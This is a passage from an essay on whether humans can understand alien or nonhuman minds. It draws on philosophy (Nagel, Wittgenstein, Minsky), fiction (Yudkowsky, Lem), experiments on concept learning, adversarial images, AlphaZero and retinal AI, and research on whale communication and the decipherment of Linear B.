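We might also overlook whatever we couldn't represent. *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis (Part 2)* (Hofweber, 2017) compares us to whole numbers that could think and might suppose that only whole numbers existed. Similarly, a researcher might translate the part of an alien's speech that she could follow and treat the rest as noise.

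### The bat and the lion

Nagel had made a different argument in his 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Bats perceive the world largely through the echoes of their own cries. A scientist could learn everything about how this works and still not know what it is like for the bat. A person who imagines hanging upside down and squeaking in the dark learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. In a passage quoted by The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinker*, Nagel argues that every experience is essentially connected with "a single point of view", which a physical theory leaves out.

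If Nagel is right, we might never be able to know what an alien's experiences are like, but we might still be able to learn how its mind works. A biologist can predict when a bat will turn, explain which echo made it turn, and say a good deal about what it wants, such as a moth. Nagel himself suggests that creatures with quite different senses might share our understanding of physics if they were rational and numerate, in a passage from *The View from Nowhere* that McGinn quotes in *Concepts of the Physical World*.

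The two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate when the alien cares about an experience itself. Suppose it shrieks every time it sheds a limb. A visitor who knows all about its nerves may still wonder whether the shriek expresses agony or relief, and whether to offer the alien an anaesthetic. She could check whether it avoids shedding limbs when it can, but to draw a conclusion she would have to assume that it avoids what feels bad. The bat argument doesn't show that this assumption is wrong, or that it would take her long to find out.

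Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Readers usually take this to mean that words get their sense from the activities people share, which Wittgenstein called a form of life, and that humans don't share enough of a lion's. Just before this remark, he describes visitors to a country with wholly unfamiliar traditions, who may master the language and still not understand the people.

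Wittgenstein's example of the visitors is more convincing than his example of the lion. Lions eat, sleep, fight and look after their young, and their keepers can often tell when they are hungry or angry. A talking lion would presumably say some things a keeper could easily follow, and Wittgenstein gives no argument that it wouldn't. The visitors might come to understand the people by living among them for long enough, as anthropologists do. This could be much harder with aliens, since a researcher might be unable to eat what they eat or breathe what they breathe. Wittgenstein does not say how much of a life people have to share to understand each other, or how long it would take them to learn enough about the rest.

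### Whether a shared world forces shared ideas

Aliens would live in the same universe as we do, and that universe may leave intelligent creatures little choice about how to think. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gives two reasons to think that humans and aliens could converse if the aliens wanted to cooperate.

Minsky's first argument is economic. Every creature has limited time, space and materials, so it needs the idea of a thing to manage its materials and the idea of a goal to manage its time. Minsky thinks aliens who took in each scene as an undivided whole, as critics might imagine, could hardly learn. Fifty features in a scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so aliens who couldn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice.

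His second reason is that the simplest useful ideas have no close alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once set out to examine every possible Turing machine, a theoretical computer that follows a table of rules, starting with the shortest tables. Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all, in effect, counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

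Minsky infers that any mind that evolves by trying simple procedures first will come across the same way of counting as ours. Changing one fact of arithmetic forces changes in others. If a shepherd decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal zero and 4 + 5 must equal 3, and she can no longer keep track of her sheep.

Minsky extends this principle to the old worry that two people might both say "green" and mean different colours. He thinks one of the two meanings will probably be vastly more complicated, so both people will have learned the simpler one. This argument doesn't answer Quine, because "attached rabbit part" is not vastly more complicated than "rabbit". The principle works best for numbers and worst for goals, since reversing all of an alien's goals, along with the way it pursues them, adds only a few symbols to a description of its behaviour.

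The experiment is also weak evidence about evolution, which doesn't work through a list of Turing machines. Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak". He accepts that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, and that we might be unable to communicate with aliens who had evolved far beyond us, except perhaps about how they account for time and space. His case against the idea that we could never begin to communicate is quite strong. If he is right, Alice can expect an alien to have goals and can perhaps discuss trade with it, but she will still have to find out what those goals are.

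Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, is more confident about what intelligence can do with little data. His story *That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change in brightness, about one per second, and the changes encode about 4.2 million binary digits over a month and a half. Researchers arrange the digits in a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 digits in each cell. After years of work, their best theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or a stage in a computation. They test theories by showing new students only the first 32 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224.

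A second grid arrives ten years later and supports the five-dimensional theory. After the third, researchers have to make a major correction to the physics they have worked out for the objects. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently.

The early part of the story is about prediction and explanation, and it makes a reasonable case that clever people could learn much more from a few pictures than most of us would guess. The story turns to the aliens' minds later, when people realise, after millennia, that some of the objects have tentacles and are trying to teach them the word for "rock". Much of the delay is because the senders take ten years over each picture. People then infer the aliens' psychology from how they might have evolved, and eventually outwit them. Yudkowsky writes that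 this works, but doesn't show how anyone checked a guess about what the aliens wanted.

To show how much information a message could hold, he imagines a reasoner with infinite computing power that tries every possible simple universe. At most, this argues against the strong hypothesis. The explorers with the keyed box also had all the data they needed, but lacked the time to search. In the story, the aliens have had contact with humans but never suspect what they are planning, because the humans pretend to be stupid. A mind that wants to mislead those studying it can be much harder to interpret than one would expect from its physics.

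### Aliens in fiction

Yudkowsky's aliens have tentacles, but they teach a word much as a human parent might, by moving objects around and making signs. In *Imagining the Alien* (2025), the astronomer S. G. Djorgovski argues that nearly all imagined aliens are copies of earthly creatures and human concerns, with examples from Greek gods to *Star Wars*. In 1835 a New York newspaper, *The Sun*, reported furry people with bat-like wings on the Moon. Later in the century, astronomers who thought they saw lines on Mars took them for irrigation canals. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi believed that Martians were sending him the letter M in Morse code.

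Djorgovski suggests that this may reflect built-in limits of the human mind. His examples are weak evidence for that, because storytellers want audiences to follow the plot, and none of these people had an alien to study. Nobody imagined quantum mechanics, either, until there were experimental results to explain. The examples are better evidence that people fill gaps in their data with assumptions based on themselves, as aAlice did. They are also a reason for caution about Minsky's list of what every intelligence must have, since he drew it up by thinking about how humans solve problems.

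The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem tried harder than most to avoid this. In *Solaris* (1961), an ocean covering a distant planet seems to keep the planet's orbit stable, which suggests that the ocean is intelligent. In more than a century of study, scientists have named and classified the enormous shapes that rise from its surface, but they can't say what the shapes are for. After researchers fire X-rays at the ocean, living copies of people from their memories appear on their station. One man meets a copy of his dead wife. The ocean has evidently read something in his brain, but he can't tell whether she is a gift, a punishment, an experiment or a reflex.

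As a thought experiment, *Solaris* shows a gap in Davidson's argument. Davidson asks what could persuade us that something was a language, but the ocean in the novel may have no language, and people take it for a mind because of what it does. The novel also gives a plausible picture of what studying such a mind might be like if the weak hypothesis were true. People fill shelves with careful descriptions of the ocean but get no better at predicting what it will do next.

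In *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists study a repeating signal from space. They use part of it as a recipe for a strange substance but never learn what the rest means, and some doubt that it is a message at all. Djorgovski describes its contents as a technology that cannot serve destructive purposes. The characters who try to make a weapon from it do fail, but they can't establish whether the senders intended this.

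Lem's scientists fail and Yudkowsky's succeed because the writers chose those outcomes, so the stories aren't evidence of which result is more likely. But they differ in how much the senders teach, which might matter in a real case. Yudkowsky's senders begin with pictures of moving objects, repeat themselves, and go on to teach words. Lem's senders, if there are any, give no lessons, and his scientists can't ask for any.

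## Experiments on how much complexity people can grasp

Psychologists have no aliens to study, so they have tested how many things people can consider together, how well people guess a machine's decisions, and whether people can learn what a machine discovered first.

### Four variables at once

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues looked for a limit on how many variables a person can relate to one another. People usually get around such a limit by solving a problem one part at a time, which makes it hard to measure. The team therefore used statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on all the others.

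For example, fertiliser might help plants more in sunlight than in shade, which is a two-way interaction. If the soil also affects how much sunlight changes the fertiliser's effect, the interaction is three-way, and if the soil's influence depends on the season, it is four-way. With two possible values for each variable, a bar graph of a two-way interaction needs four bars, and a graph of a five-way interaction needs 32.

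*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) describes an experiment in which 30 academics had to complete descriptions of interactions to match bar graphs. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

Thirty academics are a small and unusual group, but they probably read graphs better than most people, so the limit for everyone else is unlikely to be higher. A more serious weakness is that the experiment measured what people can hold in mind, not what they can work out. Someone who couldn't picture a five-way interaction could still calculate its size with a pencil in a few minutes, by adding half of the 32 bars and subtracting the other half according to a simple rule.

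Research on short-term memory gives a similar number. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit of a central memory store at three to five meaningful items for young adults. What counts as one item depends on what the person knows. "Elephant" is one item to someone who reads English, but eight separate marks to someone who doesn't know the alphabet. A researcher who had learned the right concepts could therefore hold much more of an alien's mind in memory at once than a beginner could. Those concepts would help her less if the parts of that mind interacted as Halford's variables did, because she couldn't treat any group of them as a unit without knowing the state of the rest.

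### The length of a rule

A concept can also be hard because its rule is long. The Rutgers psychologist Jacob Feldman studied Boolean concepts, which are categories defined by yes-or-no features joined with "and", "or" and "not". He measured a concept's complexity by counting how many times its shortest description mentions a feature, so "small and plain" has a complexity of two. This measure is similar to a simple version of Kolmogorov complexity.

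Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested 215 people on 41 kinds of concept. Participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number, with members of an invented species in the top half of the screen and all the other amoebas in the bottom half. After 10 to 20 seconds the screen changed, and participants had to say of each amoeba in turn whether it belonged to the species.

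People made more mistakes when the shortest description was longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups, although this doesn't affect the description's length. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.50). When Feldman looked separately at concepts with the same number of features and members, length explained between 37% and 98% of the variation.

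One of his concepts is short enough to work out by hand. Suppose three features vary: the nuclei are small or large, plain or shaded, and there are one or two of them. The species has four members:

- small, plain, one nucleus
- small, plain, two nuclei
- small, shaded, one nucleus
- large, plain, two nuclei

This list contains 12 features. The first three members are all small, and the only small amoeba that doesn't belong is the shaded one with two nuclei. We can therefore describe the species as "small and not both shaded and double, or else large and plain and double". This description contains six features, which is the length Feldman gives.

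But if we sort the members by number of nuclei instead, we can describe them as "single and small, or double and plain." This mentions only four features, so Feldman's figure is too high. Finding the shortest formula is in general computationally intractable, so he used approximate methods, which missed this shorter one.

The error affects one of Feldman's arguments. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins ranked six concepts of this size by difficulty. Feldman gives their lengths as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the ranking exactly. But the concept above is one of the sixes and its length should be four, and at least one other six can be reduced to five. The concept above is therefore as short as "small and plain, or large and shaded", the second concept in the ranking, yet people found it harder. A likely reason is that it depends on three features, while the second concept depends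 on only two. If so, difficulty depends on the number of variables as well as the length of the rule, as Halford's results would suggest. The overall trend across 41 kinds of concept doesn't depend on these two cases.

Feldman concluded that difficulty reflects mathematics rather than "some idiosyncratic and uniquely human bias". If this were true in general, aliens would find much the same ideas difficult, so we would have less reason to expect concepts that are easy for them and impossible for us. However, half of the variation remained unexplained, and the advantage for smaller groups looks like such a bias.

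*The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), a commentary published with the study, called the result important within the "restricted domain" of Boolean concepts and asked how far it would extend. It would not extend to the alien box with the 128-bit key, which has a short description that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Feldman's participants had very little searching to do, because they saw every member and non-member at once and there were never more than 16 amoebas.

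### Guessing what a machine will see

An adversarial image is designed to make an object-recognition neural network mislabel it. To a person it may look like an abstract pattern or television static, but the network labels it "bagel" or "robin" with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could predict these labels, which they called a test of "machine theory of mind".

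Eight online experiments tested 1,800 people in total. In most of them, participants were told that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and they had to guess its labels. In the first experiment, they chose between the machine's label for an image and a label it had given to a different image. They chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a harder version, they chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of participants did better than chance.

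Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this way of counting makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched the machine at least twice, and half of those who matched it exactly once. A person guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 images would match it once on average, so about 45% of random guessers would have counted as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often people agreed with it on average.

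| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or another image's label | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| One label out of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guess how the machine misread a handwritten digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |

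The figures in the two middle columns are compatible because nearly everyone did slightly better than chance, but nobody did well. In Zhou and Firestone's two versions of the 48-label task, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half of the images. An image that the machine labelled "chain-link fence" did look like one, but on 21 of the 48 images people did no better than chance.

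Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. For one image, which contained a glowing orange curve and which the network had labelled "volcano", people chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can have a curve like that. Across ten images with rival labels chosen in this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With randomly chosen rivals, agreement was 49.8%. The researchers picked the rivals to be difficult, but the network's 1,000 possible labels included the same rivals, and it was still more than 99% confident.

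In another experiment, people looked at three images of static and tried to choose the one that the network had put in a given category. They did not do significantly better than chance on any image. The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random would agree about such an image more than 90% of the time. A network and a person, choosing among difficult labels, would agree only about 10% of the time.

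The critique shows that people have little natural insight into these machines, but nobody in either study received training, so it leaves open whether people could acquire some. Zhou and Firestone did find that people became more accurate over the course of the television-static task, and suggest that familiarity helped. But the same eight images stayed on screen throughout, so people might also have improved by ruling out images they had already used.

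### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach these ideas to grandmasters.

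When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network produces thousands of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with those along lines it rejected. If a weighted sum of a few of the numbers stayed higher along the preferred line, they treated it as a candidate concept.

Many of the candidate concepts were already familiar to humans or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero, could learn them. On positions that illustrated a concept, the earlier version chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and checked that it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

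The researchers also wanted the concepts to be new, so they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it consistently better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both stages.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those puzzles, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

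| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues calculate that the average gain was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. If we ignore the three ties and assume that rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the other ten scores would rise by luck about 5% of the time.

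The study also had no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange moves in general.

One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players usually avoid this exchange, and it would have lost the game without that pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of them afterwards.

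Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions illustrating this concept have in common. So the grandmaster had become better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but no one could fully explain what he had learned. This is a real form of learning, since human experts often teach one another through examples too. But someone who learned from an alien mind only through examples might not know when her skill would stop working.

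The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some concepts from a superhuman system. It cannot show how many of the system's concepts people could never learn, because the researchers selected concepts for being easy to teach. We can't use the 97.6% as an estimate either, because the rejected candidates included familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. The researchers also tested teachability with a program as the student, and a human might succeed or fail on different concepts.

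Researchers could estimate the proportion of unteachable concepts only by taking a random sample of the concepts that help AlphaZero win, including those its earlier version couldn't learn, and giving people a long time to study each one. Schut and colleagues had limited time with their grandmasters. They think more time might have led to deeper insights, and they suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds.

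### Telling men's eyes from women's

Unlike the grandmasters, who already knew that AlphaZero had learned things about chess that they hadn't, eye doctors had no idea that they were missing anything when they looked at the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from a photograph of the retina whether a patient was male or female. The network was trained on nearly 1.8 million images, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). It scored 0.97 on a standard measure, which means that, given a random man's photograph and a random woman's, it would tell which was which 97% of the time.

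Doctors were intrigued, and some were cautious. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others soon found the same ability in their own networks, though it was often weaker. The network in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, correctly predicted sex for 85.4% of healthy eyes and 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small area that gives the sharpest vision. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, worked with a varied group of hospital patients, and their network scored 0.80, compared with 0.97 for Poplin's network on the same measure.

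The networks could predict a patient's sex, but their predictions came without an explanation. Researchers mapped which parts of a photograph most influenced a network's answer, and the maps highlighted the blood vessels, the central area around the fovea, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) judged that conclusive evidence was still lacking.

Another team used features that people could already measure, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the area around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper by the same team, reports that a statistical formula combining these features scored 77.9% in young adults. Women's retinas were greener and bluer, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. These differences gave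 people part of an explanation, but they didn't prove that the networks used the same features. The method also relied on careful measurements and a computer to combine them, so it didn't show that a doctor could learn to see the difference.

*Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, 2024) describes a direct test of whether people can learn to see what a neural network has found. Researchers led by Ipek Oruç used a network to find retinal features that differ between the sexes, then taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, they improved by an average of 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The institute reports that non-experts also improved.

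A gain of that size shows that the lessons worked, but it doesn't measure how often people answered correctly. People who began at chance and had similar scores could make a large gain by this measure and still do much worse than a network. Their accuracy might also fall on photographs from a different clinic or of diseased eyes, as the networks' accuracy did.

Years of medical experience had not taught ophthalmologists to see the difference, probably because they usually know a patient's sex already and so had no reason to look for it. Their failure was partly due to a lack of suitable training, though before the network's discovery it could have looked like a limit of human vision. Successful training came about six years after the discovery, which would surely count as a reasonable time.

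The process may now be starting again with a harder problem. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* describes networks trained on retinal images from patients with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, mainly to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women. The networks identified patients' sex well even though the training set was small, and the paper suggests that the disease may add differences between the sexes that healthy eyes don't have.

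### Learning with an answer key

In the successful experiments with chess and retinas, somebody had the right answers, which would be missing from a study of an alien's wants. The grandmasters could compare their moves with AlphaZero's, and Oruç's team knew which photographs came from men. A student who was wrong could find out immediately, without having to judge whether anyone was sincere. Alice had no such answers to check her theory against.

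These experiments also test prediction and explanation far more than interpretation. A retina has no goals to interpret, and although AlphaZero arguably has one, everyone already knew that it was trying to win. In a closer test, researchers would build an unfamiliar agent whose goals they knew and ask people to work out those goals from its behaviour. The researchers could then check whether people predict the agent well but misjudge its goals, as one version of the program that Shah and his colleagues tested did, and whether talking to the agent helps people notice the mistake.

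How long participants had to learn also matters. Feldman's participants had at most 20 seconds to study a species of amoeba, and Zhou and Firestone's had no lessons. Their failures show what is hard at first sight, which is little evidence for the weak unlearnability hypothesis. The successes are easier to interpret, because someone who learns something in an afternoon has shown that it can be learned in reasonable time. But each success counts against the hypothesis only for what that person learned.

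## Whale communication, undeciphered scripts and test messages from space

The commenter on Armstrong's post gave humpback whale song as the first piece of evidence for the weak hypothesis. The point still holds in 2026. People can describe whale sounds in great detail, but they can't translate them and have no known translations to check their attempts against.

Whether this supports the hypothesis depends on why they have failed. Ancient scripts are a useful comparison because scholars have read some and not others. A test message that a spacecraft sent to Earth in 2023 is also useful, because the people who composed it know what it contains.

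### Structure in humpback song

Among humpback whales, only males sing. A whale strings moans, grunts and squeaks into a phrase, repeats the phrase to make a theme, and sings several themes in a fixed order to make a song. A song can last up to twenty minutes, according to Griffith University's *Team looks to infant speech development to understand whale song's language-like structure*. The whale may repeat it for many hours, so a long performance contains much less distinct material than its length suggests. Most males in a population sing the same song, which changes gradually. Occasionally they replace it with a song from a neighbouring population.

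Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, looked for wordlike pieces in eight years of recordings from New Caledonia. They borrowed a method that infants use to find words in an unbroken stream of speech. In "pretty baby", for example, "ty" often follows "pre", but almost anything can follow "ty". A sudden drop in predictability suggests that a new word has begun.

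The team calculated how likely each sound was to follow the one before it, and cut the song wherever this probability was less than half the previous one. For example, if a grunt follows a moan 90% of the time but a squeak follows a grunt only 30% of the time, the team would cut the sequence moan, grunt, squeak before the squeak.

In human languages, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third, a pattern called Zipf's law. The pieces of whale song closely fitted a pattern of this kind (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Common pieces also tended to be short, as common words are. To check that their method had not created these results, the team shuffled the sounds within each song 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. They also made 1,000 versions that kept the songs intact but shifted all the cuts by a random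 number of places. The real data fitted far better than either set of altered data.

Humpback song therefore has real structure, but Arnon and colleagues do not claim that it has meaning. Music also follows Zipf's law, and *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that some strings of random letters and spaces do too. Randomness can't explain the whale results, since the shuffled songs fitted much worse, but copying might. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* reports that when people passed on meaningless sequences through a memory game, the sequences came to have statistics very similar to those of language. In a similar task, *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* found that common pieces tended to be shorter, even though the participants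 weren't communicating. Whales also learn their songs from one another, so these statistics could arise even if the songs mean nothing.

Ellen Garland, a whale-song expert who worked on the study, told Scientific American that "whale song is not a language" (*Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages*). In her view, a whole song conveys something, but its parts don't seem to have meanings of their own. Many biologists think males sing to attract mates or to deal with other males, but this is hard to confirm. According to *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture?*, researchers have yet to link a male's song to his breeding success, and current experiments can't distinguish a song that attracts females from one that whales merely find pretty.

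If Garland is right, asking what humpbacks are saying may be like asking for a translation of a violin sonata. Nobody can provide one, but that is not evidence about the limits of the human mind.

### What sperm whales do with clicks

Sperm whales are better candidates for having something to say. They live in close social groups, make decisions together and exchange codas, which are bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean. Earlier researchers had sorted these into 21 types. Sharma and her colleagues found that they could describe them better with four features:

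- rhythm, the pattern of gaps between clicks, of which there are 18 kinds
- tempo, the coda's overall length, which clusters around five values
- rubato, a gradual lengthening or shortening over successive codas
- ornamentation, an extra click at the end

The whales seem to notice these features. When two whales called at the same time, their codas differed in length by an average of 0.099 seconds, less than the 0.129 seconds expected if they had matched only the type of coda. After one whale added an extra click, the other was more likely to join in, pause or stop.

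Counting rubato as rising, falling or absent, and the extra click as present or absent, gives 18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540 possible codas. Each coda could then convey about 9 bits of information, compared with 4.4 bits for the original 21 types. The whales frequently use at least 143 of the combinations.

Sharma and colleagues studied the structure of codas, not their meaning, so these figures describe only how much the codas could convey. Similarly, a combination lock with four wheels can display 10,000 different numbers, but turning the wheels doesn't communicate anything.

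The clicks also differ in quality. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, examined 1,214 codas and found two main kinds. In one, the clicks have a single strong band of frequencies below 10 kHz, and in the other they have two. The researchers call these "a" and "i", because human vowels also differ in where their strongest frequencies lie. Most codas contain only one kind of click, which suggests that the whales control the difference. The researchers thought to look for it after a neural network they had trained to imitate codas learned the frequency patterns.

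In *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) take the comparison with human speech further, arguing that codas follow patterns like those of human pronunciation. The a-codas are generally longer than the i-codas, which come in a short and a long form. They also report that a click at the edge of a coda sometimes matches the neighbouring coda instead of its own, much as English speakers sometimes pronounce "ten pounds" as "tem pounds".

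Human vowels distinguish words, such as "bat" and "bit", but nobody has shown that the whales' vowels distinguish messages. Researchers have established one kind of meaning in codas, which can signal a sperm whale's clan. Different clans use different codas, much as people who grew up in different places have different accents.

A summer 2026 study shows how hard further progress is. Project CETI, which hopes to translate sperm whale communication, attached recording tags to 15 whales over four years and collected more than 1,000 codas. Near ships, the whales' codas became shorter and contained more a-vowels, according to Popular Science's *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby*. The changes were regular enough that researchers could predict from the codas whether a ship was present.

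David Gruber, who founded the project, asked whether the whales were talking about the ships or sounded different because of them. Nathan Merchant, an expert on underwater noise who did not take part, raised much the same question in Mail.ru's *Кашалоты начинают общаться иначе, когда рядом проходят суда*, a Russian news report. The whales might be telling each other something new, or trying to communicate the same thing in harder conditions. Similarly, we can often tell from a recording of someone's voice that they were in a noisy bar, whatever they were talking about.

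Gruber also told Popular Science that his team's models were beginning to predict whales' dives from their codas. Such predictions would be useful, but the same uncertainty would remain. A coda before a dive might be a proposal to dive, or it might sound different because the whale is preparing its body to dive.

### Asking the whales

Researchers can try to resolve such questions by playing sounds to whales and watching how they respond. *Female harbor seal (Phoca vitulina) behavioral response to playbacks* describes two earlier experiments with humpbacks. Singing whales fell silent and moved away when they heard the sounds that humpbacks make in groups. Males approached a loudspeaker when it played the sounds of sexually mature females.

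These experiments show how a sound affects a listener, which is only partial evidence of its meaning. If a man hurries out of a room after someone shouts "Fire!", he may have understood the word, or he may have reacted only to the shouting.

In August 2021, scientists in Alaska tried something closer to a conversation. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* describes how they recorded a call from a group of nine humpbacks and played it the next day to Twain, a female at least 38 years old. Four observers who didn't know when the sound was playing took notes for twenty minutes before, during and after the playback. Twain stayed within 100 metres of the boat throughout the twenty-minute playback. But the scientists had only one call, and they didn't know what it meant or whether Twain found it interesting, rude or incoherent.

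Sharma and colleagues think playback experiments will be needed to find out what codas mean. They advise caution, because the eastern Caribbean population is extremely vulnerable and the experiments could have lasting effects on it. Researchers first need to understand the structure of codas well enough to change one feature at a time.

Yovel and Rechavi (2023), in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, describe three obstacles to talking with animals. First, an AI system can generate new animal sounds, but it is very hard to know what context they belong to, and people will always be biased by how humans perceive the world. Second, any meaning a system proposes needs testing in controlled experiments on how the animals respond, because these systems easily pick up accidental correlations. Third, Yovel and Rechavi argue that animals communicate in only a few contexts, such as alarm and courtship,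 which leaves people little means of talking to them about anything else.

Only the first two of these are difficulties in understanding animals. If a species has signals only for danger and mating, someone who learned them all would understand everything there is to understand.

### Why decades of failure prove little

Decades of study have produced surprisingly few hours of whale recordings. Sharma and her colleagues used what was then the largest collection of sperm whale data, from fieldwork between 2005 and 2018. Its 8,719 codas, each under two seconds long, would play in less than five hours. The data included the order and the whale's identity for only 3,948 of them. National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs* reports that Arnon and colleagues had more than 30 hours of humpback song.

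Context is even scarcer. A linguist in a village can see that people say a certain word when they hand each other bread. Whales spend most of their lives out of sight, and a microphone doesn't record what they were looking at or what had happened earlier.

Researchers are also still working out which features of the clicks to record. When the commenter wrote in early 2022, nobody had described rubato or the a- and i-codas. Recording only the number and timing of clicks would have been like recording how long each English vowel lasted but not which vowel it was.

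The failure to translate whale communication so far gives us little reason to prefer any one of three explanations: it is beyond human understanding, it is understandable but we have too few recordings, or it contains no messages to translate. People would probably have failed by now in all three cases. The theory of translation without a dictionary suggests that more recordings could help if whales have a rich language and communicate about some of the same subjects as we do, but perhaps not if their repertoire is small.

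### Two scripts from Crete

Ancient scripts avoid some of these uncertainties, because we can be fairly sure that their writers meant something. At the start of the twentieth century, the archaeologist Arthur Evans found clay tablets on Crete in two related scripts, which he called Linear A and Linear B. Scholars have read Linear B since the 1950s, but specialists don't generally accept any reading of Linear A.

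The American classicist Alice Kober made an important advance on Linear B in the 1940s without knowing how any of it sounded. She noticed groups of words that began with the same signs but had different endings, as Latin words do. In a script with one sign per syllable, the Latin words "domino" and "domina" would be do-mi-no and do-mi-na. The last signs, "no" and "na", differ but share a consonant. From such patterns, Kober could infer that certain signs shared a consonant without knowing which consonant it was.

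Michael Ventris, a British architect, extended this work into a grid in which signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel. He then guessed that some words found only on the Cretan tablets were names of local towns, and that one of them could be ko-no-so, or Knossos. Each correct guess also fixed the sounds of other signs in the same row and column. In 1952, as he filled in the grid, he began to find Greek words, although he had expected the language to be related to Etruscan.

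The following year, a tablet he hadn't used supported his reading. It showed pictures of vessels, and his values for the signs spelled out the Greek for "tripod" beside a tripod and "four-handled" beside a pot with four handles.

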